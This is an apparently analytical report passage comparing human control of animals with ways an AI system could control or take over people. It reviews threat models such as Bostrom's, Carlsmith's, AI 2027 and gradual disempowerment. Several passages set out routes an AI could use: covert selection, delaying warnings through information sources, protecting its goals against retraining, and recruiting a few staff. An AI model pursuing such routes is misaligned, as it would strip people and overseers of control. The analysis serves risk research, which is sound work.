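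In one simulation of sterile-male releases, 0.91% of females initially preferred wild males by a factor of four. These choosy females became more common each generation, but the population still died out. When their initial share was 3.03%, the population recovered and they eventually took over. Choosy females also did well when releases stopped too early and resumed after the population rebounded, because they multiplied during each pause. The same happened when operators saved money by releasing fewer sterile males as the wild ones declined. The model is simple, and the outcome can change with migration or the strength of the preference, but it gives a good reason not to cut back when a pest is nearly gone, even though that is when a campaign looks least worth its cost.

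### People as a target

People would be difficult to suppress by the standards of pest control because, unlike goats on an island, they live on every continent and travel constantly. But they breed slowly, so their numbers would take a long time to recover from heavy losses. An AI system might also keep up a campaign indefinitely, whereas human pest controllers lose interest or run out of money.

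People differ from pests mostly in how much they can find out. Anticoagulants such as warfarin work because a rat can't connect an illness with something it ate days ago. People often struggle to make such connections over long delays too. Cigarettes had been popular for decades before large studies in 1950 gave strong evidence that they cause lung cancer, and tobacco companies disputed it long afterwards. But doctors keep records and can compare thousands of patients. Once they know a cause, everyone else can learn of it without falling ill first. A delay therefore gives whoever is causing harm some time, but probably not the years of undisturbed use that warfarin had.

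Sharing warnings makes an even greater difference to the sterile insect technique, which depends on females never learning that most of the males around them are sterile. People who couldn't have children would see doctors, who would soon notice a pattern. They would also have plenty of time to do so, because five human generations take about 135 years.

The Judas goat method relies less on the target's ignorance. Members of resistance movements have suspected their friends of being informers and gone to great lengths to find the real ones, but police have still infiltrated these movements repeatedly. The members need company and help nearly as much as goats do. If they trust nobody, they are safer but can't organise much, just as goats that fled from every newcomer would have struggled to find mates.

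Pests also can't strike back at the people suppressing them. Some local fishermen, however, did threaten Project Isabela. They wanted more fishing permits from the national park, and a few put goats back on islands to pressure it. At a protest in 2004, fishermen threatened on one sign to release goats on Fernandina, the only large Galápagos island where herbivores had never been introduced. Fishermen also brought goats to islands for food. Carrion and colleagues count at least nine reintroductions between 2000 and 2011. After six goats appeared on Santiago in 2009, removing them and monitoring the island cost $32,393. A few people who knew what the park cared about could therefore cause it considerable expense.

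An AI system that tried to reduce the human population would face billions of people who could work out what it needed. Unless it could already maintain itself without people, it would also be removing those it depended on. Until AI systems can do that, the comparison with animals is least convincing for deliberate suppression as a route to takeover.

However, an AI system wouldn't have to remove everyone to take over. About a third of the money spent on Santiago went on removing the last thousand goats, which the park had to do only because a few survivors could have restored the whole population. People who survived but couldn't organise or recover any power wouldn't prevent a takeover, so extinction would require much more than a takeover does.

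### Suppression that nobody intends

In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts ate crops across the American plains. Several states paid bounties for them, and farmers burned them, crushed them and dragged tar-covered pans across the fields to catch them. None of this did much good. Then the locusts disappeared, and the last known living specimens date from 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argues that the species retreated to a few river valleys in the mountains between outbreaks, and that settlers accidentally exterminated it there by ploughing and flooding the soil that contained its eggs.

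Skylarks in Britain have declined by more than half since the 1970s, partly because farmers began to sow cereals in autumn instead of spring. Autumn-sown crops are too tall and dense for skylarks to nest in by late spring, so the birds raise fewer broods. The farmers contributed to this decline without any hostility toward skylarks, and they didn't need to know anything about the birds' habits to do it.

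Taking habitat works very differently from pest control. Nobody has to search for the last survivors, because an animal that needs a marsh can't escape its draining by hiding. The area doesn't need to be very isolated either, since animals that arrive from elsewhere find nothing to live on. When the decline serves nobody's purpose, taking habitat isn't control in Grace's sense, but it can still leave a species' future entirely up to someone else, as it has with gorillas.

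For people, the equivalent would be an AI system that took land, water or energy they needed and used it for something else. The system wouldn't intend to harm anyone, so it could pass tests for hostility towards people. If it pursued its goal openly, it could also pass tests for deception, even if a side effect was that people had too little left.

Unlike skylarks, people would notice and could object, but this advantage has not always been enough. Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants, largely to make room for sheep. The tenants understood why they were being evicted and could warn their neighbours, but the landlords owned the land and had the army on their side. In 1792 some tenants gathered the sheep and tried to drive them out of the district, and the government sent soldiers to stop them.

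People now own the land and power stations that AI systems use, and governments can limit how much those systems take. The danger of unintended suppression depends mainly on whether this continues. If AI systems made most decisions about who gets land and energy, people could know they were losing out and still be unable to stop it.

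## Whether intelligence explains human control, and whether AI would be in the same position

People who explain why humans control animals usually name intelligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on regulating AI, mentions in passing, as if it were undisputed, that intelligence "is what bestowed us dominion over the planet". This claim is the second premise of the argument from animals to AI. If it is wrong, a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still be no better placed to control them. Control can also come from other advantages. The landlords who cleared the Scottish Highlands had land and soldiers, but they were no more intelligent than their tenants.

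### What planning adds

Much of the control described so far took thought. Grandin had to work out what cattle see in a chute, and Knipling based his campaign on the fact that a female screwworm mates only once. McHugo, Dover and MacHugh (2019), in *Unlocking the origins and biology of domestic animals using ancient DNA*, think that people needed this kind of insight from the start. They acknowledge that some ants keep fungus gardens and others guard aphids in return for honeydew, a sugary liquid that aphids excrete. But they argue that human domestication was different in kind, because it took conscious planning and an understanding of how another species behaves and breeds.

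Planning makes control faster. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, quotes a figure of 30 million years for leafcutter ants to domesticate their fungus fully. Belyaev's team had a fox wagging its tail by the fourth generation. Planning also widens the range of species people can control, since people who had learned to keep one kind of animal could try another, while ants that farm fungus can't switch to sheep.

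### Domestication without a plan

Many archaeologists now think that early domestication was slow and unintended. Spengler and colleagues date this change of view to about 2009, and *Conceptualizing emergent animal farming and infectious diseases* finds that in most current models, people began keeping animals gradually and, at first, unconsciously. Rye probably began as a weed in fields of other cereals and became a crop later. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, think that ordinary wording hides this lack of intent. For example, "Ancient people domesticated mice" suggests a decision, unlike "mice evolved domestication traits".

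Dogs are the best-studied case. Sceptics had objected that wolves could not have turned into dogs quickly enough unless people bred them. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with a simulation. Each wolf had a tolerance of humans between 0 and 1. Every year the wolves competed for scraps near human camps, where tolerant wolves did better, and for wild food, where wary wolves did better. Wolves that got no food starved. Pups mostly resembled their parents, and no humans chose which wolves bred. The population could still split into a tolerant group and a wary one within 15,000 years.

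The simulation shows only that there was enough time. It can't show whether people left enough scraps, or whether they killed any wolf that came close. But other evidence also fits an unplanned start to domestication. *Mating system of free-ranging domestic dogs and its consequences for dog evolution* finds that street dogs of both sexes have several mates, unlike most wild canids, and suggests that this change helped dogs adapt, without human help, to life around people. According to *Living Technology*, a study of sled dogs, dogs were genetically distinct from wolves at least 15,800 years ago, long before the earliest evidence of dogs bred for specialized work.

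Domesticating sheep, goats and cattle probably required more deliberate acts, though hunters who spared the females may have been thinking only of next year's meat. McHugo and colleagues have a stronger case with later domestications, in which people already knew what a domestic animal was and set out to domesticate another species.

The timing also counts against intelligence as the full explanation. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but McHugo and colleagues' dates suggest that people have kept sheep, goats, cattle and pigs for only the last 10,000 or 11,000 years. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world around then, and people in all these places are unlikely to have become cleverer at about the same time. McHugo and colleagues mention a better explanation, that the wild climate swings of the last ice age made farming nearly impossible, and the steadier climate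 afterwards let farming groups outgrow their neighbours.

The number of species that a people domesticated does not measure its intelligence either. Spengler and colleagues criticise anthropologists who puzzle over why the peoples of Africa and the Amazon domesticated so few animals, pointing out that Europeans also domesticated few, since most domestic animals come from Asia.

### Fish that keep shrimps

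Longfin damselfish on the reefs of Belize tend small patches of algae and chase other fish away. Brooker, Casey and colleagues (2020), in *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism*, found swarms of tiny shrimps over about 27% of the patches kept by the most dedicated farming species, compared with 4% of those kept by damselfish that farm less intensively. The shrimps swim towards the smell of the longfin damselfish. When the researchers removed the damselfish, other fish attacked the shrimps much more often.

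Damselfish with a swarm of shrimps spend more time chasing intruders and less time eating than those without one. Yet they have larger energy reserves, apparently because the shrimps' waste fertilises the algae. In 15 hours of observation, the damselfish made only three suspected attempts to eat their shrimps.

Brooker and colleagues call this domestication. It is a weaker example of control, since the fish doesn't seem able to get the shrimps to do anything different. Ants exert more control. Grace's examples include ants that move aphids between feeding places, and ants that lead caterpillars out to feed by day and bring them into the nest at night. It is hard to deny that this is herding, even though no ant understands it.

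So intelligence isn't strictly necessary for control, given a few million years of evolution. It isn't sufficient either, as city rats show. Grace adds in AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants do not rule gnats. Even among people, intelligence seems to bring only a moderate advantage. She cites an estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ.

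Butterick goes furthest, doubting that an AI system would need to be intelligent to dominate people. He expects that one that did so would be "brutally stupid", which would lead people to underestimate it. A recommender that changes what people want is a mild example. But a stupid system would have the same limitation as the ants, because it could control people only in the ways it happened to learn in training.

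Controlling other species also does not guarantee a long future. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the assumption that general intelligence is obviously valuable, partly because it has given humans nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics. This argument is about survival, and a species could still control many others for several thousand years before destroying itself.

### Culture as the source of human power

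Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate other species because of "collective brains", groups of people who learn from each other and pass on what they have learned, so that knowledge builds up over generations. A clever person alone on a hillside with wild sheep and no tools would go hungry, but a shepherd of ordinary ability does well there because he has inherited tame sheep, a trained breed of dog, a set of commands and the knowledge of how to build a fence.

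Individual people are less impressive than this dominance suggests. Collins (2016) recounts in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* that in matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to outguess the other, chimpanzees settle on the mathematically correct strategy faster than people do.

Culture can solve problems in food preparation that an individual can't. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by soaking and toasting the root at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses this example of Henrich's to explain why some customs have to persist even when intelligent people see no reason for them. Small amounts of cyanide have no taste and do their damage slowly. A clever cook who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would poison the family without finding out why, much as rats fail to connect warfarin with their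 illness.

If Henrich is right, larger and better-connected populations should build up more know-how. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports that studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania support this, finding richer technology on more populous islands. Islands differ in many other ways, so experimental evidence helps. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple learning programs produce virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. They did best when learning from others was easy and the population was large but only partly connected.

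In the same experiment, reasoning ability mattered a good deal for innovation, so the results don't support an explanation based on culture alone. Henrich can accept this, since a group needs members who can learn and improve things. His claim is about whether culture or intelligence came first. He told Harvard Magazine that human cultural capacities "didn't just pop up as a byproduct of intelligence", but were a specialised product of natural selection. *Animal and human innovation* describes a stronger version, by Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich, in which living and learning together made people inventive and raised their IQs.

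Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. Humans control many animals because they combine enough intelligence with accumulated knowledge, large numbers and the ability to cooperate. If any one of these were missing, humans would lose most of the control described in the earlier sections.

### Would AI have these advantages too?

This looks reassuring at first, because a machine slightly smarter than a person wouldn't automatically gain the kind of power people have over animals. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Similarly, the Manhattan Project employed around a hundred thousand people for several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. Grace argues that an AI would have to be on the scale of a society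 to outdo one.

But AI systems can draw on the same inheritance as Bob. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written down, and AI systems that work alongside people could also pick up much of the know-how that exists only in habits or in the layout of a factory. Grace guesses that AI will be better than people at both absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating. If so, the objection to premise 2 is a reason to worry more about AI.

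*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists social contact, accurate transmission and a variety of ideas as three things that help a population innovate. Copies of an AI model should do very well on the first two, since they can exchange messages constantly and each copy keeps everything the original learned. They may do worse on variety, because a million copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make the same mistakes, and Derex and Boyd's groups did best when they were not fully connected. A mixture of different models would have less of this problem.

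Grace puts more weight on what society lets AI do. Bob's power depends on whether anyone will employ him, pay him or listen to him. AI systems don't own property or vote, and the money they earn goes to their owners. People have reason to distrust them, and could instead give important jobs to humans using simpler AI tools. These are real obstacles for a system trying to gain power for itself, but they depend on decisions that people can change. Companies have allowed AI agents to do more every year since she wrote.

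She also argues that the fair comparison is between AI agents and people equipped with the latest AI tools. If the tools improve as fast as the agents, the gap may stay small. A commenter on her essay replied that an AI working with another AI would outperform a person working with one, because the person would slow the pair down. This is already plausible for quick decisions. But the delay matters little for a large decision that takes months, so people could stay involved in those decisions if they wanted to.

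### When the less intelligent party is in control

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that there is only one model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

Hinton explained how this works in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and her hormones reward her for being kind to it. These reactions evolved because babies whose mothers lacked them tended to die. In this report's terms, the baby steers its mother without understanding her reactions.

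The baby isn't quite the only example. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* describes a study in which cats asked their owners for food with a sound that included frequencies similar to those in an infant's cry. *Cats and owners interact more with each other after a longer duration* mentions a suggestion that purring is a "manipulative" way to solicit care, perhaps left over from how kittens behave towards their mothers. Spengler and colleagues note that, from a plant's point of view, wheat and maize have got people to change nearly every ecosystem on Earth in their favour.

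Cats are the more troubling case for people. Our reaction to crying evolved to benefit babies, but cats can use it too. A companion chatbot can likewise benefit from feelings that people evolved to have for each other, whether or not anyone designed it to.

Hinton draws the hopeful lesson that developers should build AI with something like maternal instincts. He accepts that such a system might be able to rewrite its own code, but thinks it wouldn't remove its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts switched off. In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he describes AI that wants people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

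A baby's control over its mother is narrow, however. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where they live, what it eats and who looks after it. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants partly because "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026), but this also makes his plan a poor way to keep control. If AI systems decided humanity's future and people couldn't dismiss them, that would be a takeover as defined at the beginning, even if the systems were devoted to us. Hinton might reply that this is the best outcome available once machines are much cleverer than people.

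The example also depends on a reaction that evolution produced in mothers. Nobody has shown that developers can build an equally dependable reaction into an AI system, and even the evolved one can fail, since mothers in many species abandon their young when food is short. Less intelligent parties can evidently influence more intelligent ones, but only where the right reaction already exists, so people would have to create it in AI before they needed it.

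### Talking and bargaining

The fourth premise was that a capable AI might be able to use the same routes to control people, and might have reason to. People differ from livestock in several ways that could prevent this, beginning with language.

Grace thinks ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and mending things in places that people can't reach. She is responding to the common argument that advanced AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants, which she thinks gets the reason for the lack of trade wrong. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and generously sets their daily wage at $5. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, and she reckons that the floor of a small cafeteria collects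 about 50 grams of crumbs. Ants could therefore sweep it for $5 a day, far less than a human cleaner costs.

People don't hire ants, because they can't tell the ants what they want done or what they would pay. Both sides would benefit from even a simple deal, such as the ants leaving the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. AI systems can talk to people, so Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails on the most important point.

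Honeyguides are evidence for her view, because these wild African birds trade with people and each side can signal to the other. The birds lead people to wild bees' nests and eat the wax after the people have taken the honey. In Mozambique, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that honey-hunters who used a special call were about three times as likely to find a nest with a bird's help as those who made other sounds.

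One objection is that ants probably couldn't remember an agreement or apply an instruction to a new situation, so even with a perfect translator, we might not get them to sweep the floor. People can do both, which further weakens the comparison between ants and people. But the objection also suggests that a much more capable AI might find people too slow or unreliable for most of the work it wanted done.

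The most serious difficulty, which Grace raises herself, is that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, and points out that even a creature with no skills can agree to get out of the way. Economists would add that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but that doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough to live on. Engines replaced working horses even though the horses understood people's signals well enough to do their jobs.

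Being able to talk also doesn't force the stronger side to bargain. Slave owners in the American South spoke the same language as many of the people they enslaved. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that humans couldn't negotiate with a far more capable AI or contest what it did. That claim is too sweeping as long as people control something the AI needs. Without that, people would have to rely on the AI's willingness to keep its promises.

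Bargaining is most useful against suppression, because people can use it to show that they are worth more alive and free. It can also reduce dependency while there is another supplier to turn to. It does little against environment design or selection, because a ranking or a shortlist takes effect without anyone agreeing to it. Language even makes people easier to steer, since a chatbot can tell them they were right, whereas a sheepdog can direct sheep only with its body and stare.

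### Noticing, warning and making laws

People can work out that something is manipulating them, tell millions of others and pass a law against it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) bases its whole approach to AI on this ability. It compares AI to a gorilla already in the room and recommends designing institutions rather than trying to chain it. These institutions would use monitoring and checks and balances so that no one actor in society, human or artificial, can dominate the others. People have dealt with powerful organisations this way, with mixed but real success.

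Grace imagines that if advertising became much better, defences against it would soon become much better too, and that AI systems known to want power would find it hard to get any. She allows that such systems might still persuade people to give them power, for instance by presenting themselves as an oppressed minority.

These defences work best against suppression and the cruder kinds of steering, which cause visible harm. But Butterick expects a dominating system to go unnoticed for a long time, because people would resist one they noticed. Selection is the easiest route to hide, because each rejected job applicant sees one rejection, and only someone with access to thousands of them could find the pattern. Environment design is hard to spot for the same reason, although regulators can demand the data. People may notice dependency too late to do anything about it, as with the bank that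 could no longer lend without its AI system.

The whole defence also depends on how people learn of dangers, which they do through news feeds, search engines and, increasingly, AI models. An AI system that influenced these sources could delay a warning without having to suppress it.

### Building and supplying AI

People design AI systems and supply the electricity they need to run, which is a large difference from the relationship between cows and farmers. Suppressing people would therefore be self-defeating for any AI system that can't yet sustain itself. This dependence also gives people leverage, within the limits described in Lo and Zhao's model.

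But needing others is a common reason to want to control them. A dairy farmer controls cows because the farm depends on their milk, and pays little attention to squirrels. Butterick likewise expects AI to use people as its instruments, because they are plentiful, easy to manipulate and able to keep the power grid running. As long as AI depends on people, it has more reason to control them through environment design, steering, dependency and selection, and less reason to harm them.

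This leverage is also held by relatively few people. A fairly small number of companies make the chips and run the data centres, and most people have no way to switch an AI system off. An AI system would therefore need cooperation only from enough staff in the right places.

### Inspecting and retraining

People can run an AI model through thousands of tests, study what happens inside it and train it to behave differently, whereas a horse can't examine its rider's brain or breed gentler riders. Of the four differences, only this one could in principle stop all five routes, because people can use it to change the system's goals instead of blocking a particular method.

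*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects this ability to disappear. On that view, if anyone activates a superintelligence before working out how to give it the right goals, nobody will ever be able to change its goals or regain control of it. Hinton's remark about mothers helps explain why. If a caring system would refuse to have its care removed, a system with a harmful goal would have the same reason to protect that goal. This argument concerns a system that has already escaped human control, so it gives no reason to doubt that companies can retrain the models on their own servers today.

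Today's problems in controlling AI are more ordinary. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but not reliably enough to list its goals. Testers mainly find the faults they look for. For example, people mistook models' flattery of users for good service until someone measured it. Williams and colleagues found that removing one fault can produce another.

Retraining also requires someone willing to do it. A company may hesitate to change a model that its customers love, and an institution that can't function without a system will put off replacing it. Dependency can therefore weaken this protection even while every technical tool for inspection still works. The protection can also weaken if the people chosen to make the decision are those who trust the system most.

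### Why an AI would manage people

An AI system might be able to control people but have no reason to. It could instead ignore them, trade with them or remove them, as people do with most animals.

One optimistic argument starts from how species with different interests usually get along. Some cooperate, which biologists call mutualism. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among grazing gelada monkeys and leave the monkeys' young alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among the monkeys, but in only 25% away from them. Other species avoid conflict. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, since getting out of the water is easier than killing them all. The most common relation is indifference, as between people and most plankton.

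On this argument, catastrophe is rare in nature, and greater capability doesn't make it more likely. An AI able to wipe people out would also be better at avoiding them, finding new sources of energy and thinking of ways to cooperate. Since capability makes every option easier, we can't predict from capability alone which one an AI would choose.

That last step is right, since a system that can destroy people won't necessarily do so. But it doesn't follow that AI would treat people as people treat the average species. Most species escape human attention because they have nothing people want and don't live where people build. Humans would be much harder for an AI to overlook, since they use the same land and electricity and can switch it off. Animals on good farmland are a closer comparison, and people have usually managed or displaced those. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that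 the world's livestock weigh more than ten times as much as all its wild mammals. The sample of living species is also biased, because it excludes those that people wiped out.

Indifference can also be deadly, as it was for the Rocky Mountain locust. *Why They Disagree* records the common argument that most possible goals have no place for humans, so a capable AI with the wrong goal would compete with humans and displace them. The argument's weakness is that developers don't pick at random from all possible goals, and models trained on human writing may end up with goals much closer to ours than a random choice would be.

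Mutualism is the most interesting of the three patterns for the question of control. Its defenders accept that cooperation between AI and people could look like domestication, and suggest this might be no worse than what happened to cats. That may be true, but even a comfortable domestic animal is under someone else's control. The argument gives some reason to think people would survive, but much less reason to think they would stay in charge.

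Grace gives another reason to doubt that AI systems would want to take over. She has many goals, such as finding romance, and taking over the universe would help with nearly all of them if it took no effort. It would take so much effort that she never considers it. AI systems might have the same attitude, especially if their goals concern the next few weeks rather than the next few centuries. She imagines an AI system that tries to increase Amazon's market share within the law. It never comes close to wanting to kill anyone, but people buy enormous amounts from Amazon and often wonder whether they buy too much.

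She offers this as a fairly harmless outcome, and it is also a good example of managing people. The system controls its customers much as a rider controls a horse, and it doesn't need to take over anything because rearranging a page takes almost no effort. So her argument works well against a sudden bid for power, but it doesn't remove the motive to use easy methods of control for modest goals. Many such systems would not necessarily add up to a takeover, since each might control only a small part of people's lives and they could work against each other.

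At present, an AI system with a goal of its own would find it hard to ignore people and would lose a lot by removing them. Its remaining options are to trade with people or to manage them, and the two often go together. An employer, for example, pays wages and also decides who gets the good shifts. Trade is enough when people would agree to what the system wants. The system has most reason to manage them when they would refuse, or when asking would reveal a goal that they would want to correct. If AI systems later become able to sustain themselves, they will have less need to do either. People will then be less like dairy cows, which a farmer keeps for their milk, and more like herons living in a marsh the farmer wants to drain.

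## Which AI threat models include these routes

According to the argument from animals to AI, a threat model that considers only force or persuasion would miss some ways that AI could take over. This criticism is more serious if many published threat models are that narrow. Most of the well-known ones include at least one of the five routes, and a few describe something close to keeping livestock.

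### Sudden takeover

The best-known of these threat models comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system becomes good at designing AI and improves itself until it is far more capable than people. It then secretly gathers money, computers and human helpers, and behaves well for as long as people could still stop it. Once it no longer needs to hide, it acts openly. Bostrom imagines that it might kill people on purpose, or might build on such a scale that it destroys their habitat, much as ploughing destroyed the Rocky Mountain locust's.

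The helpers needn't know what they are doing. In a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008, the AI orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive in the post. Unlike a leader sheep, this intermediary only does manual work and doesn't lead anyone else.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates how likely each is by 2070, given the ones before it.

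1. People become able to build AI systems that make plans, act on them and understand how to gain power (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems do seek power, and cause enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
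6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The routes of control matter most at the fifth step. He lists ways AI systems could gain power, including hacking, money, infrastructure, weapons, social influence and people's reliance on the systems' expertise. His argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

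Carlsmith has since argued that the classic case for sudden takeover assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. An AI with a fair chance of failing would have to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do by cooperating. If it had only a few ways to take over, such as lying to people or hacking data centres, then training it not to do those things might be enough to prevent a takeover.

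The routes of control complicate both points. A failed coup exposes the system that attempts it, but a system that leaves one good candidate off a shortlist probably won't be exposed, and it can try again at the next vacancy. A system that never lies or hurts anyone can still steer people by choosing which three hotels to mention. A system too weak for a coup might therefore turn to these routes, although it is far from obvious that many small adjustments would add up to decisive power.

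### Takeover through trusted advice

In the simplest story of takeover by persuasion, an AI on an isolated computer talks its keeper into letting it out. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 by playing the AI in typed conversations with volunteers. The first two let him out, but he never published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the volunteers.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is much more detailed. In the darker of its two endings, an AI system becomes the trusted adviser of the company that built it and of the US government. Its help is so good that losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. The few people who remain suspicious lose access to information that might prove them right. The government lets the AI build factories and robots. In 2030, once the AI can manage without people, it kills them with biological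 weapons.

In this scenario, the AI gains little of its influence through persuasion and most of it because officials depend on it and because it affects what they know. It looks after people only while it needs them, so suppression follows dependency, which is a believable order. Nobody has tested whether officials would behave like this.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control in which no AI system has to seek power.

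1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in each of these roles, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
3. Strikes, votes and boycotts lose much of their force, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests.
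4. Losses in one area weaken people in the others. A company that earns its money without workers can spend some of it on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
5. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse any of this. In the worst case, they can no longer afford what they need to live.

States funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, because governments that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to pay less attention to what citizens want.

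Farm animals depend on the humans who control them, whereas in this model it is mostly the institutions that depend on people. That dependence gives people leverage over institutions, and they lose it when institutions no longer need them. Working horses, similarly, were stabled and fed for as long as people needed them to pull carts. People could also come to depend on AI-run institutions at the same time as those institutions stop depending on them.

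It would be a takeover only if AI systems ended up with the power, rather than a handful of owners or nobody. Another gradual account from 2025 is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a convergence of smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which wear institutions down until society collapses. Such a collapse might leave no one in charge, human or AI.

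### Competition among AI systems

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published a scenario called the Production Web in 2021. In it, companies automate their management one after another, because those that keep human managers are too slow to compete. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in ways their own boards can't follow. People get cheap goods and see little reason to object. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

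This scenario combines selection with suppression. Nobody decides on the selection, as in Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI, and the suppression is more like draining a marsh than laying poison. The scenario doesn't require an AI system that wants to rule anyone, but it does require regulators not to intervene for a long time while people run short of water. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats competitive pressure mainly as something that makes all the other risks more likely. That seems a better way to treat it, since competition also explains why officials in *AI 2027* would accept an adviser they don't understand.

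### Extinction as a chain of failures

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is more cautious about extinction. It lists five steps that would have to happen in order: an AI-related process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence. A financial crash or even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't by itself kill everyone, because people live in many different places and some can adapt. The last thousand goats on Santiago cost so much to find for the same reasons.

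Their second chain leads to permanent disempowerment and doesn't require a disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI, lose the ability to influence what happens, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone isn't enough to cause this. People can still recover if they keep real decision rights, can replace a system, and have institutions able to change the arrangement.

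They describe the general problem as a gap between two quantities:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> is the capacity of AI systems, at time *t*, to do things with serious consequences. *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and stop those systems. If *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>, the gap *G* widens. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the formula is only shorthand.

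It does help explain why the routes of control matter. *C*<sub>control</sub> depends partly on who holds the relevant jobs, what information reaches them and whether they could manage without the system they oversee. An AI system that influenced any of these could widen the gap without becoming more capable.

### Comparing the models

Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* comes closest to the comparison with animals. It argues that AI is more likely to domesticate people than to kill them, because an AI clever enough to want to survive would realise that it needs people to pay server bills and stop squirrels chewing through the cables. The AI would do better to find and reward "human champions and partners", and the many people who benefited would defend it, much as drivers defend motorways that split neighbourhoods. The essay also expects companies and governments to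 use AI to put troublesome people on no-fly and no-bank lists. It is commentary without much evidence, and its reason for doubting extinction applies only until machines can pay their own bills and maintain their own cables.

The table shows whether each route is among a threat model's main causal steps. "Selection" here means selecting people or institutions. Developers' selection of AI systems isn't counted because it occurs in nearly every threat model.

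| Threat model | Environment design | Steering | Dependency | Selection | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's sudden takeover | Absent | Mentioned: the AI recruits human helpers | Absent | Absent | Central: it kills people or destroys their habitat |
| Carlsmith's six steps | Mentioned: control of infrastructure | Mentioned: social influence | Mentioned: reliance on AI expertise | Absent | Mentioned: weapons are one option |
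| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Mentioned: sceptics lose access to information | Central: the AI wins officials over | Central: officials can't face losing it | Absent | Central: it kills people once it can manage without them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Mentioned: AI makes more of the culture | Mentioned: content may exploit human weaknesses | Central: institutions stop needing people | Mentioned: competition favours institutions that replace people | Mentioned: people may lose the means to live |
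| Production Web | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: people enjoy the cheap goods | Central: companies with human managers fall behind | Central: companies use up what people need |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Absent | Absent | Central: institutions depend on AI | Absent | Central: extinction is one endpoint |
| Mercatus Center | Mentioned: bans cut people off from services | Mentioned: human champions act for the AI | Central: too many people benefit to remove it | Mentioned: the AI picks whom to reward | Absent: killing people would be self-defeating |

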